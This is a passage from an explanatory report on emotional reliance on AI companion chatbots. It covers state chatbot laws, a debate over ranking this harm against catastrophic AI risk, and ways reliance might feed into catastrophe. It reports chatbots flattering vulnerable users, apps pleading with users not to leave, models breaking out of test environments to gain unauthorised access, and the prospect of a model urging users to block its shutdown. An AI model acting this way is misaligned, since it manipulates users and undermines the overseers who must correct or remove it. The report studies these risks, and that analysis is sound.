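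A sudden closure can also cause the kind of distress that Do and colleagues found after other shutdowns and restrictions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2025 because he thought it could effectively ban the technology for minors. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but argued that young people need to learn to use AI.

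Parental controls are disputed too. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers them to age verification and blanket bans, which she regards as failed ideas from social media policy. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to a federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, arguing that a 16-year-old and a nine-year-old need different limits and that families disagree about what is right for each.

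### What the law requires

There were about 100 state chatbot bills in 2026 through the end of July, of which 16 had been signed. California and New York have since added two more laws. Most of the bills require chatbot companies to disclose that the chatbot isn't human, respond to signs of suicide risk, keep it from posing as a licensed professional and report on safety each year. According to JCOTS, several states focused on minors because a White House order discouraging state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

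The two newest laws go beyond disclosure and regulate how chatbots behave with anyone under 18. The table draws on the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026):

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 July 2027 for most duties | 1 January 2027 |
| Behaviour | Companies must take reasonable measures against romantic interest, claims to feelings, excessive flattery and encouraging emotional reliance | No flattery, personal opinions, implied relationship or unprompted questions about feelings |
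| Memory | Off by default | No use of health or personal matters from earlier sessions or more than 12 hours ago |
| Oversight | Risk assessments and independent audits | Complaints to the attorney general, who can sue |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | $25,000 per violation |

New York's law covers almost any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation, and it may prohibit ordinary kindness. If a 15-year-old mentions that her dog has died, a chatbot might break the law by later asking how she is feeling. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who said it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

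California's law is more precise but has gaps. When there is a threat of self-harm, the text lets companies connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting parents, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that they must alert parents. Companies must notify a parent, if practicable, once they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The first audits aren't due until 2029, and companies with revenue under $500 million, probably including the makers of most specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032. SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's duties towards minors. Since California laws normally take effect on 1 January, this appears to leave six months without the three-hour reminders.

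Companies have influenced these rules. OpenAI supported SB 1119. Many advocacy groups withdrew support for SB 243 after changes requested by industry, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games. Firms have continued to seek exemptions for key products, as McQue reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026). Enforcement could also be weak because state attorneys general have few staff to spare.

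Congress has not passed a chatbot law. In June 2026 the House approved a children's online safety package, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The package would require chatbots to tell minors that they aren't human, offer crisis resources and suggest a break after three hours. Several senators called it "toothless", and a Senate committee advanced its own bills in August, Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports. The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions and require age verification for everyone else. The SAFE BOTs Act would fund a badly needed four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health, but would also block states from legislating on the same matters. Since September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission has been questioning companies including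 Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI about how they test companions and protect children.

China regulates services for adults as well as children. Its rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026, and the authorities named emotional dependency among the risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The rules cover services that simulate a person's personality and sustain emotional interaction with the public, but exempt ordinary customer service, according to Just Security. Providers must not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). Providers that break the rules can be held liable. The rules aim to protect national security as well as users' health.

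### Comfort, sudden changes and adult choice

Making a chatbot colder for everyone could deprive isolated people of comfort even if they use it without problems. The middle case of the earlier estimate put the harm from dependence at about 4,000 healthy years lost and the benefits at about 3,000 gained. A measure that removed a third of the benefit would have to remove at least a quarter of the harm to break even. In the low case, losing just 3% of the benefit would cancel out the gain from ending dependence. Removing manipulative goodbyes is a much better trade-off because users lose almost nothing of value.

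People who already rely on a chatbot suffer when it suddenly changes. Nicholas Peoples, an emergency doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital, compares a therapist's death, which affects perhaps 30 patients, with an update that takes a therapist from 100 million people overnight. But the distress arises partly because the company let these bonds form, and delaying the change lets more people form them. The company can reduce the distress by giving notice and letting users adjust gradually.

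Peoples has also argued for outside regulation in the New England Journal of Medicine. He told Harrison Dupré, in *Doctors Warn That AI Companions Are Dangerous*, that no company wants to give up an advantage before its rivals do. OpenAI quickly brought back GPT-4o after users protested, which supports his point. A rule that applied to every company would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious.

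The objection from autonomy is harder to answer. A 50-year-old may enjoy an affectionate Replika, know that it is a program and neglect nobody in her life. She can fairly ask why a legislature should make it less affectionate. In the liberal tradition since John Stuart Mill, her own good isn't a sufficient reason to restrict her. Even a rule for minors can burden adults too, because adults in New York will have to pass an age check before a company can offer them the features the law bans for children.

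Some supporters of regulation reply that the choice may not be fully hers. *Are We Still Rational Actors?* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companions can gradually wear down a user's ability to decide, so a single warning is not enough. The paper favours continuing protection, including "protective friction", which makes risky use a little harder. Peoples also cites an MIT study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, in which only about 6.5% had gone to a chatbot looking for companionship. But people can still choose to stay in a relationship they didn't seek, such as one with a colleague they fell in love with.

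The argument that restrictions protect users' autonomy is convincing for some features but not for companionship as a whole. A chatbot that pleads with a user to stay after she says goodbye interferes with a decision she has already made, so banning such pleas would protect her autonomy. A daily time limit for all adults would override the choices of many people who are in full control of their use. The evidence that companions weaken people's judgment is also too limited to justify treating every adult user as incapable of choosing.

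JCOTS proposes a sensible compromise in which chatbots would by default be less flattering, less humanlike and unable to engage in romance, but adults with an account could turn off these limits. A student who wants help with a cover letter would get the plainer version, while the Replika user could keep her affectionate one. People who are already dependent would probably turn the limits off, so the defaults would do more to prevent dependence than to end it.

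## Arguments over whether it should rank below catastrophic risks

People who put catastrophic risk first argue that even a small chance of mass death matters more than the harm to some chatbot users, which they rarely deny. Their opponents reply that people are being harmed now, while the catastrophe may never happen. A third group sees no need to choose between the two. Most of this debate has been about other present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs, so the arguments need some adapting to apply to emotional reliance.

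### Catastrophe first

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called preventing human extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The signatories were comparing extinction with other disasters, not with present harms from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord had made a fuller case in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, which stresses how much an existential catastrophe would destroy, how permanent the loss would be and how little the world spends on preventing it. Applied to chatbots, the argument runs like this:

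1. An AI catastrophe could kill millions of people, or everyone, while emotional reliance does serious harm to a small share of users.
2. Nobody could undo the catastrophe, while most people can recover from dependence on a chatbot, and companies can change their products.
3. Few people work on preventing a catastrophe, so one more researcher achieves more there.
4. The catastrophe is likely enough, and preventable enough, for that work to matter.
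5. Therefore the next researcher or grant should go to preventing a catastrophe.

The first two premises are mostly right. Suicide is also irreversible, and a teenager can't get back the years when classmates were making friends, but neither loss would stop the rest of society from learning and doing better. The claim about neglect is weaker because it can stop being true as funding grows, and because there is also little research on emotional dependence.

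A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that people should stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the risks AI poses today. *Big bang, low bar* responds that in ordinary risk management, the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. Homeowners follow this principle when they insure against a fire they don't expect. But the principle shows only that catastrophe deserves some attention, and ranking it first would require at least rough estimates of how likely and how severe each risk is.

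### A million people against a small chance

Suppose that dependence on chatbots costs a million people a tenth of a healthy year each, every year for a decade. These are round numbers, not estimates. The total loss is:

1,000,000 × 0.1 × 10 = 1 million healthy years

Suppose also that someone might use AI to start a pandemic in the same decade, and that it would kill 100 million people who would otherwise have had 40 more healthy years each, a loss of 4 billion healthy years. If the chance of this happening is 1%, the expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) is 40 million healthy years, forty times the certain harm from dependence. The two are equal when the chance is 1 in 4,000, and dependence is the bigger problem if the chance is lower than that.

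But a foundation can't buy the removal of a whole problem. It needs to know what its money would change. Say that one grant could prevent a tenth of the harm from dependence, which would save 100,000 healthy years. The table shows what the same grant would save if the foundation spent it on preventing the pandemic instead:

| Chance of the pandemic | Grant cuts the chance by a thousandth | By a hundredth | By a tenth |
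|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 400 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 1% | 40,000 | 400,000 | 4 million |
| 10% | 400,000 | 4 million | 40 million |

The work on dependence does more good than the pandemic grant in four of the nine cases. This is true even when the chance of 100 million deaths is 1%, if the grant would lower that chance only to 0.999%.

Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and on average the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability at 0.01% to 0.35% for the same date. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The survey set the threshold at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, while one of the tournaments required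 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

The answer also depends on whether future people count. Suppose the pandemic has a one in a thousand chance of leading to human extinction, and that 100 billion people would otherwise have been born and lived 70 healthy years each. Their expected loss is 7 billion healthy years, which nearly triples the stakes. If 100 trillion people would have been born, the stakes rise about 1,750-fold, and preventing the pandemic ranks higher in every cell of the table. Ord gives future people great weight. Other philosophers give no weight to lives that never begin, because no one exists to be deprived of them.

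When a calculation of expected harm includes enough future people, evidence about the probability hardly affects the result. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. The comparison is fair when the calculation includes 100 trillion people, but it doesn't fit a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people who are alive today. That would give each living person about a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying in the pandemic, roughly an American's chance of dying on the road in a year. Governments spend heavily on road safety without appealing to future generations to justify it.

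The table's columns are a bigger problem for the catastrophe-first view than its rows. A trial can show whether a programme reduced dependence by a tenth, but not whether a grant cut the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 0.99%. Researchers can test parts of the work, such as whether a safeguard stops a model from giving instructions for making a virus, but how much this reduces pandemics remains a judgment. That is a reason to distrust precise answers from the table, but not to assume that the work achieves nothing.

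### Present harms first

Richards and colleagues, four AI researchers of whom one is a vice president at Google, make the best-developed case for the opposite ranking. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, has argued along similar lines that playing down existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Their reasoning, extended to emotional reliance, is roughly this:

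1. Researchers have observed the harm, and some of the people harmed have names.
2. Companies and governments can try remedies and find out whether they work.
3. Forecasts of AI become less reliable the further ahead they reach.
4. Governments, funders and researchers can deal with only some problems at once.
5. Therefore they should deal with present harms first.

Richards and colleagues object to making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, though they don't want research on it to stop. They compare it to the risk of an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but is so unlikely that little money is spent on preventing it.

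Emotional reliance fits the first premise less neatly than facial recognition or faked videos do. Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine are identifiable people, but nobody has established that a chatbot caused either death. It is also unclear why a harm should rank higher because its victims can be named. A food inspector acts on contaminated meat without knowing who would have eaten it. Named victims do matter as evidence, because investigators can read their chats and interview their families.

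The premise about remedies is true, but it gives less reason for optimism than it seems to. Emotional reliance may be hard to fix even if it is easy to study, and researchers have not yet shown that any remedy helps dependent users.

Another version of the argument doesn't depend on counting victims. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, a 2023 essay by a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston's Applied Ethics Center, argues that the real danger is a slow loss of abilities that make people human, such as making their own judgments. It doesn't discuss companion chatbots, but someone who no longer practises making up after a quarrel might lose a similar ability. The worry is serious but has little data behind it. Anyone who ranks it above catastrophic risks can't argue from observed harm, because a gradual change in human character is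 a forecast, as those risks are.

### What the progress of 2026 changes

The Scientific American essay dismissed catastrophe as science fiction because AI was far from being able to set goals and plan how to reach them. That was a reasonable description in 2023, but it is now out of date. AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. The argument that catastrophe is speculative because AI can't plan or reason therefore no longer holds.

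Richards and colleagues relied more on physical constraints. An AI that killed off humanity would need mines, power stations and chip factories that ran without people. They expected robotics to develop more slowly than software, and each step towards full automation would give people a chance to intervene. AI's ability to produce proofs and computer code doesn't refute this argument, but the argument covers only an AI that turns on humanity by itself. A terrorist with an AI model's instructions for making a virus wouldn't need automated mines. Richards and colleagues accept that misuse of AI could cause massive loss of life, so the two camps disagree less about that kind of catastrophe than their slogans suggest.

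AI has advanced faster than many people expected, which supports the premise that forecasts are unreliable. This is a problem for both sides, because forecasts this poor can't justify much confidence that a catastrophe is remote. They also make it hard to know which safeguards will be useful in ten years.

Some people mistakenly treat AI progress as proof of danger. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises two publications of that year, "AI 2027" and "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", for holding that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. According to El Louadi, both depend on a chain of three steps in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes far more intelligent than people, and turns out to have lethal goals. A machine's ability to prove hard theorems is evidence for the early steps, but little evidence about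 what such a machine would try to do.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2040, a 20% chance that its goals would then conflict with ours, and a 25% chance that such a conflict would end in catastrophe:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 2.5%

If a year of rapid progress raises the first figure to 90%, the result rises to 4.5%. Even if superintelligence were certain, the result would be only 5%. For progress to raise the result further, it would have to raise the other two figures as well, perhaps because developers have less time to test each model before they build the next. That may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

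The pace of change also weakens the case for prioritizing present harms, because the harm observed today may be a poor guide to the harm in three years. Most of what researchers have observed about emotional reliance comes from models that companies have since replaced. A chatbot that remembers years of conversations and speaks like an old friend could do more harm than the ones in the trials, or less if developers train it well.

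### Do the two concerns compete?

The third position rejects the contest. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, argues that people should generally assume that claims of one AI worry distracting from another are false. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, compared the quarrel to geothermal engineers being angry at carbon capture scientists. The argument has three premises:

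1. People who start to worry about one AI risk don't worry less about the others.
2. Different people do much of the work on each risk, and some work helps with both.
3. Concern about one risk can bring new money and political interest to AI as a whole.
4. Therefore nobody usually needs to rank them.

Even Richards and colleagues agree that some work helps with both emotional reliance and catastrophic risks. Their example is research on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, which would be as useful for a companion app that encourages reliance as for a more dangerous model.

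The best evidence for the first premise comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All of them then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, or how significant their impact would be.

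The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently change how people saw immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms after existential headlines | First result | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Rose by 0.18 | Rose by 0.12, not significant after correction |
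| Their likelihood (1–10) | Rose by 0.36, not significant after correction | No clear change |
| Their impact (1–10) | Fell by 0.42, just short of significance after correction | No clear change |

The correction allows for the many comparisons, some of which will show apparent effects by chance. The fall in perceived impact is the only hint of distraction, and it didn't reappear in a larger sample. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

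The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper is slightly stronger than its results. They found no consistent sign of distraction after people had read five headlines once, which is different from years of news coverage. Their examples of immediate harm were bias, misinformation and job losses, so the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction affects concern about teenagers who can't stop using Character.AI. Participants can also give every risk the highest rating, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly distinguishes between distraction in individuals, which the experiments count against, and effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which they leave open. According to the University of Zurich, Gilardi himself drew the modest conclusion that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

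Evidence about institutions is older and less direct. In late 2023 a researcher in AI governance, whose own sympathies were closer to the catastrophe camp, checked whether that spring's wave of extinction warnings had drawn attention away from present harms. The signs mostly pointed the other way:

- Most effects of interest in extinction on Google searches for present harms and the people campaigning against them were too small to distinguish from zero. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise, and searches about copyright seemed to fall.
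- In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant.
- President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.
- At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables about risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one with democracy and rights.

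The summit is the best example of crowding out, although its organisers argued that countries needed to meet about global dangers and could deal with the other harms through existing channels. The data are a good reason to doubt that extinction warnings caused support for other work to collapse. But none of these measures concerned emotional reliance, and something else, such as ChatGPT's success, could have raised interest in every AI topic at once. Support for other work might still have grown faster without the warnings.

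*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that technology executives talk about extinction to distract from the damage their products do. It argues that the executives' prominence may have other causes, and that companies also show strong concern about immediate harms that could hurt their brands. These objections weaken the claim but don't disprove it, because a company can worry about bad publicity over a teenager's death and still prefer a hearing about superintelligence.

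A voter can become more worried about both engineered viruses and her son's chatbot in the same week, but working hours are limited. A legislative committee that spends Tuesday on companion apps can't use that day for anything else, and an engineer who is retraining a model to be less flattering isn't testing its knowledge of viruses. Whether one cause loses out depends on whether total resources grow, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that a cause has been crowded out. Suppose a foundation divides $10 million equally between present harms and catastrophic risks. After a frightening year, it raises the total to $14 million and gives $8 million to catastrophic risks. The share for present harms falls from 50% to 43%, but those projects receive $1 million more than before.

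The two issues also compete more for some resources than for others. A clinical psychologist who studies loneliness can't easily switch to biosecurity, so worry about pandemics is unlikely to draw many psychologists away from the field. Legislators and general AI safety staff can switch, and either issue can take their time from the other. States passed many chatbot laws in 2026, so concern about catastrophic risks has clearly not pushed chatbots off the agenda. Someone who puts catastrophic risks first might wonder whether legislators should have spent that time on them instead.

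Concern about everyday harms might help efforts to reduce catastrophic risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a parent's worry about Replika could become support for stricter rules on AI in general. But concern in a message test is weak evidence that laws will follow, and rules written for companion apps may do nothing about catastrophic risks such as the use of AI to make viruses.

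### How experts and the public rate the risks

Saeri and colleagues' survey comes closest to an expert ranking. Experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025, and could revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. They rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, then chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most. They chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8%). "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity.

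That category includes emotional dependence, but it also covers people who trust AI in a medical emergency, and one expert illustrated it with lawyers who had submitted briefs containing invented material. Another expert wrote about suicides linked to using AI as a therapist under a different heading, the loss of human agency. The rankings of eighth and twentieth are therefore not specific to emotional reliance.

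The severity scale also had no area for mental health or relationships, although its ten areas included physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. An expert could count a suicide as physical harm, but had no obvious place to record that a million people were slightly lonelier. This may partly explain the gap between the two rankings. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have been weighing concerns that the scale didn't fully capture. They also suggest that some risks outside a person's expertise may come to mind more easily.

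The panel gave every risk on the list, even overreliance, a more than 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so this doesn't mean the experts expected companion apps to kill a million people. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. And the survey had no question about how easily each risk could be reduced, a factor that decided several of the cases in the worked example.

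Polls show that Americans worry about both catastrophic and more familiar harms from AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September survey of 2,140 adults, about eight in ten thought that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. About as many said the same of protecting workers, so the answers don't show which concern the public ranks higher.

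*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 69% of American adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people "a lot" or "somewhat". In an earlier Pew survey, 50% expected AI to harm people's ability to form meaningful relationships, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). Someone could agree with either statement without thinking of emotional reliance, for example because colleagues now ask ChatGPT for help instead of one another. Pew later asked about chatbots and loneliness, which is closer to the subject.

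The 73% and 69% figures don't show that Americans rank the two risks about equally, because one is the share who are concerned about a possibility and the other is the share who expect something to happen, whether or not they think it matters much. To inform the ranking, a survey would need to describe emotional dependence separately from other kinds of reliance, then ask people to divide a fixed sum between reducing it and preventing a catastrophe.

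## Whether emotional reliance could contribute to a catastrophe

Emotional reliance and catastrophic risk may be linked. Chatbots that harm users attached to them could be an early sign that developers can't control what they build. A chatbot could also influence people who trust it, and its users might fight to keep it running even if it were dangerous. Over decades, people might leave so much to AI that they lose control of their own societies.

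Even a weak link between emotional reliance and catastrophe could change where reliance ranks among AI risks. In the earlier worked example, a 1 in 4,000 chance of a pandemic was as bad as all the harm from dependence, so if reliance raised the chance of such a disaster by 1 in 4,000, its expected harm would double. No study could detect so small a change, so this arithmetic can make almost any link look important. It is more useful to ask which steps of each proposed link researchers have observed.

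### Is the harm a warning sign?

In September 2025 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, said that Adam Raine's death showed "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic" if AI became smarter. Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert* (2025) reports that he argued OpenAI had not intended ChatGPT to behave as it did with the teenager. He thinks developers always get something slightly different from what they asked for, and that the difference matters more as AI becomes more capable. He also thinks a superintelligent AI with slightly wrong goals would wipe out humanity.

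*AI-Induced Psychosis*, an essay on the website of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a fuller case, with delusions as its example. Chatbots can explain why it is dangerous to flatter someone who is losing touch with reality, and then do it anyway. Three days after releasing a sycophantic update to ChatGPT in April 2025, OpenAI replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", but the essay cites examples of ChatGPT still flattering users that August.

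Some of those users might have become ill without a chatbot. Soares and Yudkowsky respond by imagining a man called John who agrees that flattery can push vulnerable friends towards psychosis but keeps flattering them. Nobody should give John great power, even if his friends would have become ill anyway. This is a good answer, and it means their argument requires evidence that the developer tried and failed to prevent the chatbot's behaviour, but not proof that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

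An article in Psychiatric Times (2025) offers a more ordinary explanation. It attributes the harm to chatbots' focus on engagement and validation, which companies have little reason to fix because they mainly want profit and a higher share price. The April update fits this explanation well, since OpenAI released it despite doubts among its own staff. On this view, the harm is like that from a car sold with bad brakes, and stricter testing and liability would prevent most of it.

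A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, disagrees, arguing that "this isn't just negligence" and that making AI reliably do what people want is an unsolved scientific problem. Both explanations could be right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that training goals capture only part of what developers intend, and that competition can force companies to choose between releasing products quickly and reducing risk.

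Soares and Yudkowsky sum up the deeper problem as "you don't get what you train for". The April update is a poor example of this, because OpenAI trained for approval and got a model that sought it. Training for the wrong thing, as OpenAI did, could also be disastrous in a more powerful system, but it isn't evidence that training gives a model drives that nobody rewarded.

Three kinds of evidence would help to decide between the explanations:

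- **Models trained without a reward for engagement.** If these are just as sycophantic, commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, includes a partial test. The researchers took a model that Anthropic uses to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless, and gave it 360 situations that invited a chatbot to take over the user's judgment. Choosing the replies it scored highest made such takeovers neither much rarer nor much more common. So removing the engagement motive may not be enough, although human ratings can favour pleasing replies even when nobody is trying to increase use.
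- **Fixes that carry over to new situations.** OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies in under 6% of targeted tests, down from 14.5%. Soares and Yudkowsky expected companies to suppress the visible symptom, so they wouldn't count this against their view. But if continued failure supports a theory and success doesn't count against it, the theory needs a harder test. One would be whether a model that has learned not to praise bad business ideas also stops endorsing delusions, without any further training.
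- **Companies' internal records.** The lawsuits against OpenAI may show whether it knew of a workable fix and rejected it to keep people using ChatGPT.

The chatbot cases are good evidence that developers can't yet get exactly the behaviour they want, but weak evidence that this will end in catastrophe. PBS has reported more direct evidence of the control problem since Soares spoke. In summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Emotional reliance adds little to that evidence. Even if Soares is right, reliance is a symptom of poor control rather than a cause of catastrophe, so reducing it wouldn't make AI easier to control.

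### Could a trusted chatbot be used to influence people?

Suppose a technician at a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses talks to a companion chatbot every night. A hostile government that gained control of the app might use it to learn the technician's routine or persuade him to leave a door unlocked. An AI system with harmful goals of its own might do the same. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which collects risks described in earlier research, includes the concern that emotional trust makes users more likely to take advice and disclose personal information.

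Strong evidence shows that chatbots can persuade people, but most of it has nothing to do with attachment. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained to persuade and up to 27% more persuasive when instructed to use a particular strategy. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

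The participants in that study had no history with the chatbot, so the results show that a chatbot can change opinions without a bond, but not whether a bond would make it more influential. A bond might also change how the influence works. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year may do what it asks without the reasons a stranger would have to give. People may also be more willing to do a favour for a companion than to change their politics for one.

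Evidence about attachment itself is much thinner. In *Who's in Charge?*, users who seemed more attached to Claude were more likely to show signs of having adopted a distorted belief or acted against their own values. But someone in a crisis may be both more attached and easier to mislead, and the study used the same AI model to rate both the attachment and its apparent effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. Those with a more favourable attitude to AI corrected fewer of its mistakes. This is some evidence that liking AI makes people less careful, but a favourable attitude to AI in general is very different from emotional attachment to a particular chatbot.

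A better reason for concern comes from the Cold War, when East German agents courted secretaries in West German government offices, and some of the women passed them secret documents for years. A chatbot can't meet anyone in person, but it could court thousands of people at once.

Attachment is probably more dangerous in a plot against a laboratory than in an election. A chatbot with 100 million users might have 150,000 (0.15%) who are strongly attached to it. If it changed the votes of a third of them, it would gain 50,000 votes. If ordinary persuasion changed the votes of just one in a thousand of the other users, it would gain about 100,000. But a plot against a laboratory might need only one person, and then deep influence over a few people would be more useful than slight influence over millions.

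Researchers could safely test whether attachment itself makes people easier to exploit. They could give people a warm or a cold chatbot for a month, as Kirk and colleagues did, and ask them to keep a made-up code word secret. The chatbot would then ask for the word. If many more people gave it to the warm version, that would be the first good evidence of the effect. For now, influence through attachment is plausible but almost untested, and a catastrophe would also require a target with dangerous access and someone, or some AI system, able to use it.

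### Would users protect a dangerous AI from being switched off?

OpenAI had already restored GPT-4o once, for paying subscribers, after the protests of August 2025. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to other models, and announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

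The #keep4o campaign tried to change OpenAI's mind again. Users on Reddit planned street protests in San Francisco and other cities (PiunikaWeb, 2026). In a *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), campaigners called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained that OpenAI had broken a promise to give plenty of notice. More than 20,000 people signed a petition (Briefly, *More than 20,000 sign a petition for OpenAI to resurrect GPT-4o*). Some users began building their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

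This time OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on the planned date but left it available to software developers (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

The 0.1% figure makes the campaign look smaller than it was. If 200 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would be 200,000. Most of the others couldn't choose GPT-4o because they didn't pay for ChatGPT. But not all the campaigners were emotionally attached to GPT-4o. Some had built creative projects or accessibility tools around it, and anyone can sign a petition.

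The two episodes show that attached users can organise quickly, and that a company may give in when it has little to lose. They don't show that users could keep a dangerous system running. OpenAI wasn't responding to an emergency in either case, and the second campaign failed. The company also hadn't shut GPT-4o down, since developers could still use it. If a model were helping terrorists to make viruses, many of its fans would presumably want it shut down too, and a government could order its removal even if they objected.

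Acting would be harder if the danger were uncertain. Suppose tests suggest a 5% chance that a popular model has a serious hidden flaw. The company might wait a week for better evidence, partly because it knows that users attached to the model will object to losing it, and that week could be too long. But attached users would be only one source of pressure. A hospital that used the model to manage its records would have a stronger case for delay, and the company would also lose revenue by withdrawing the model.

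Homemade versions are a separate problem because a company can't recall a copy that runs on somebody's own computer. But recreating GPT-4o's warm manner with another model doesn't copy the abilities of a more dangerous system. Copying those abilities would require access to that system's weights, the numbers that training produces.

It would be more worrying if a model itself urged users to prevent its removal. Some companion apps already send pleading messages when people try to end a conversation, so it isn't hard to imagine one doing the same to avoid being removed. The GPT-4o campaign is good evidence that users will defend a chatbot they love, but only weak evidence that this would stop anyone from dealing with a real threat.

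### Could people gradually lose control of society?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and governments currently serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
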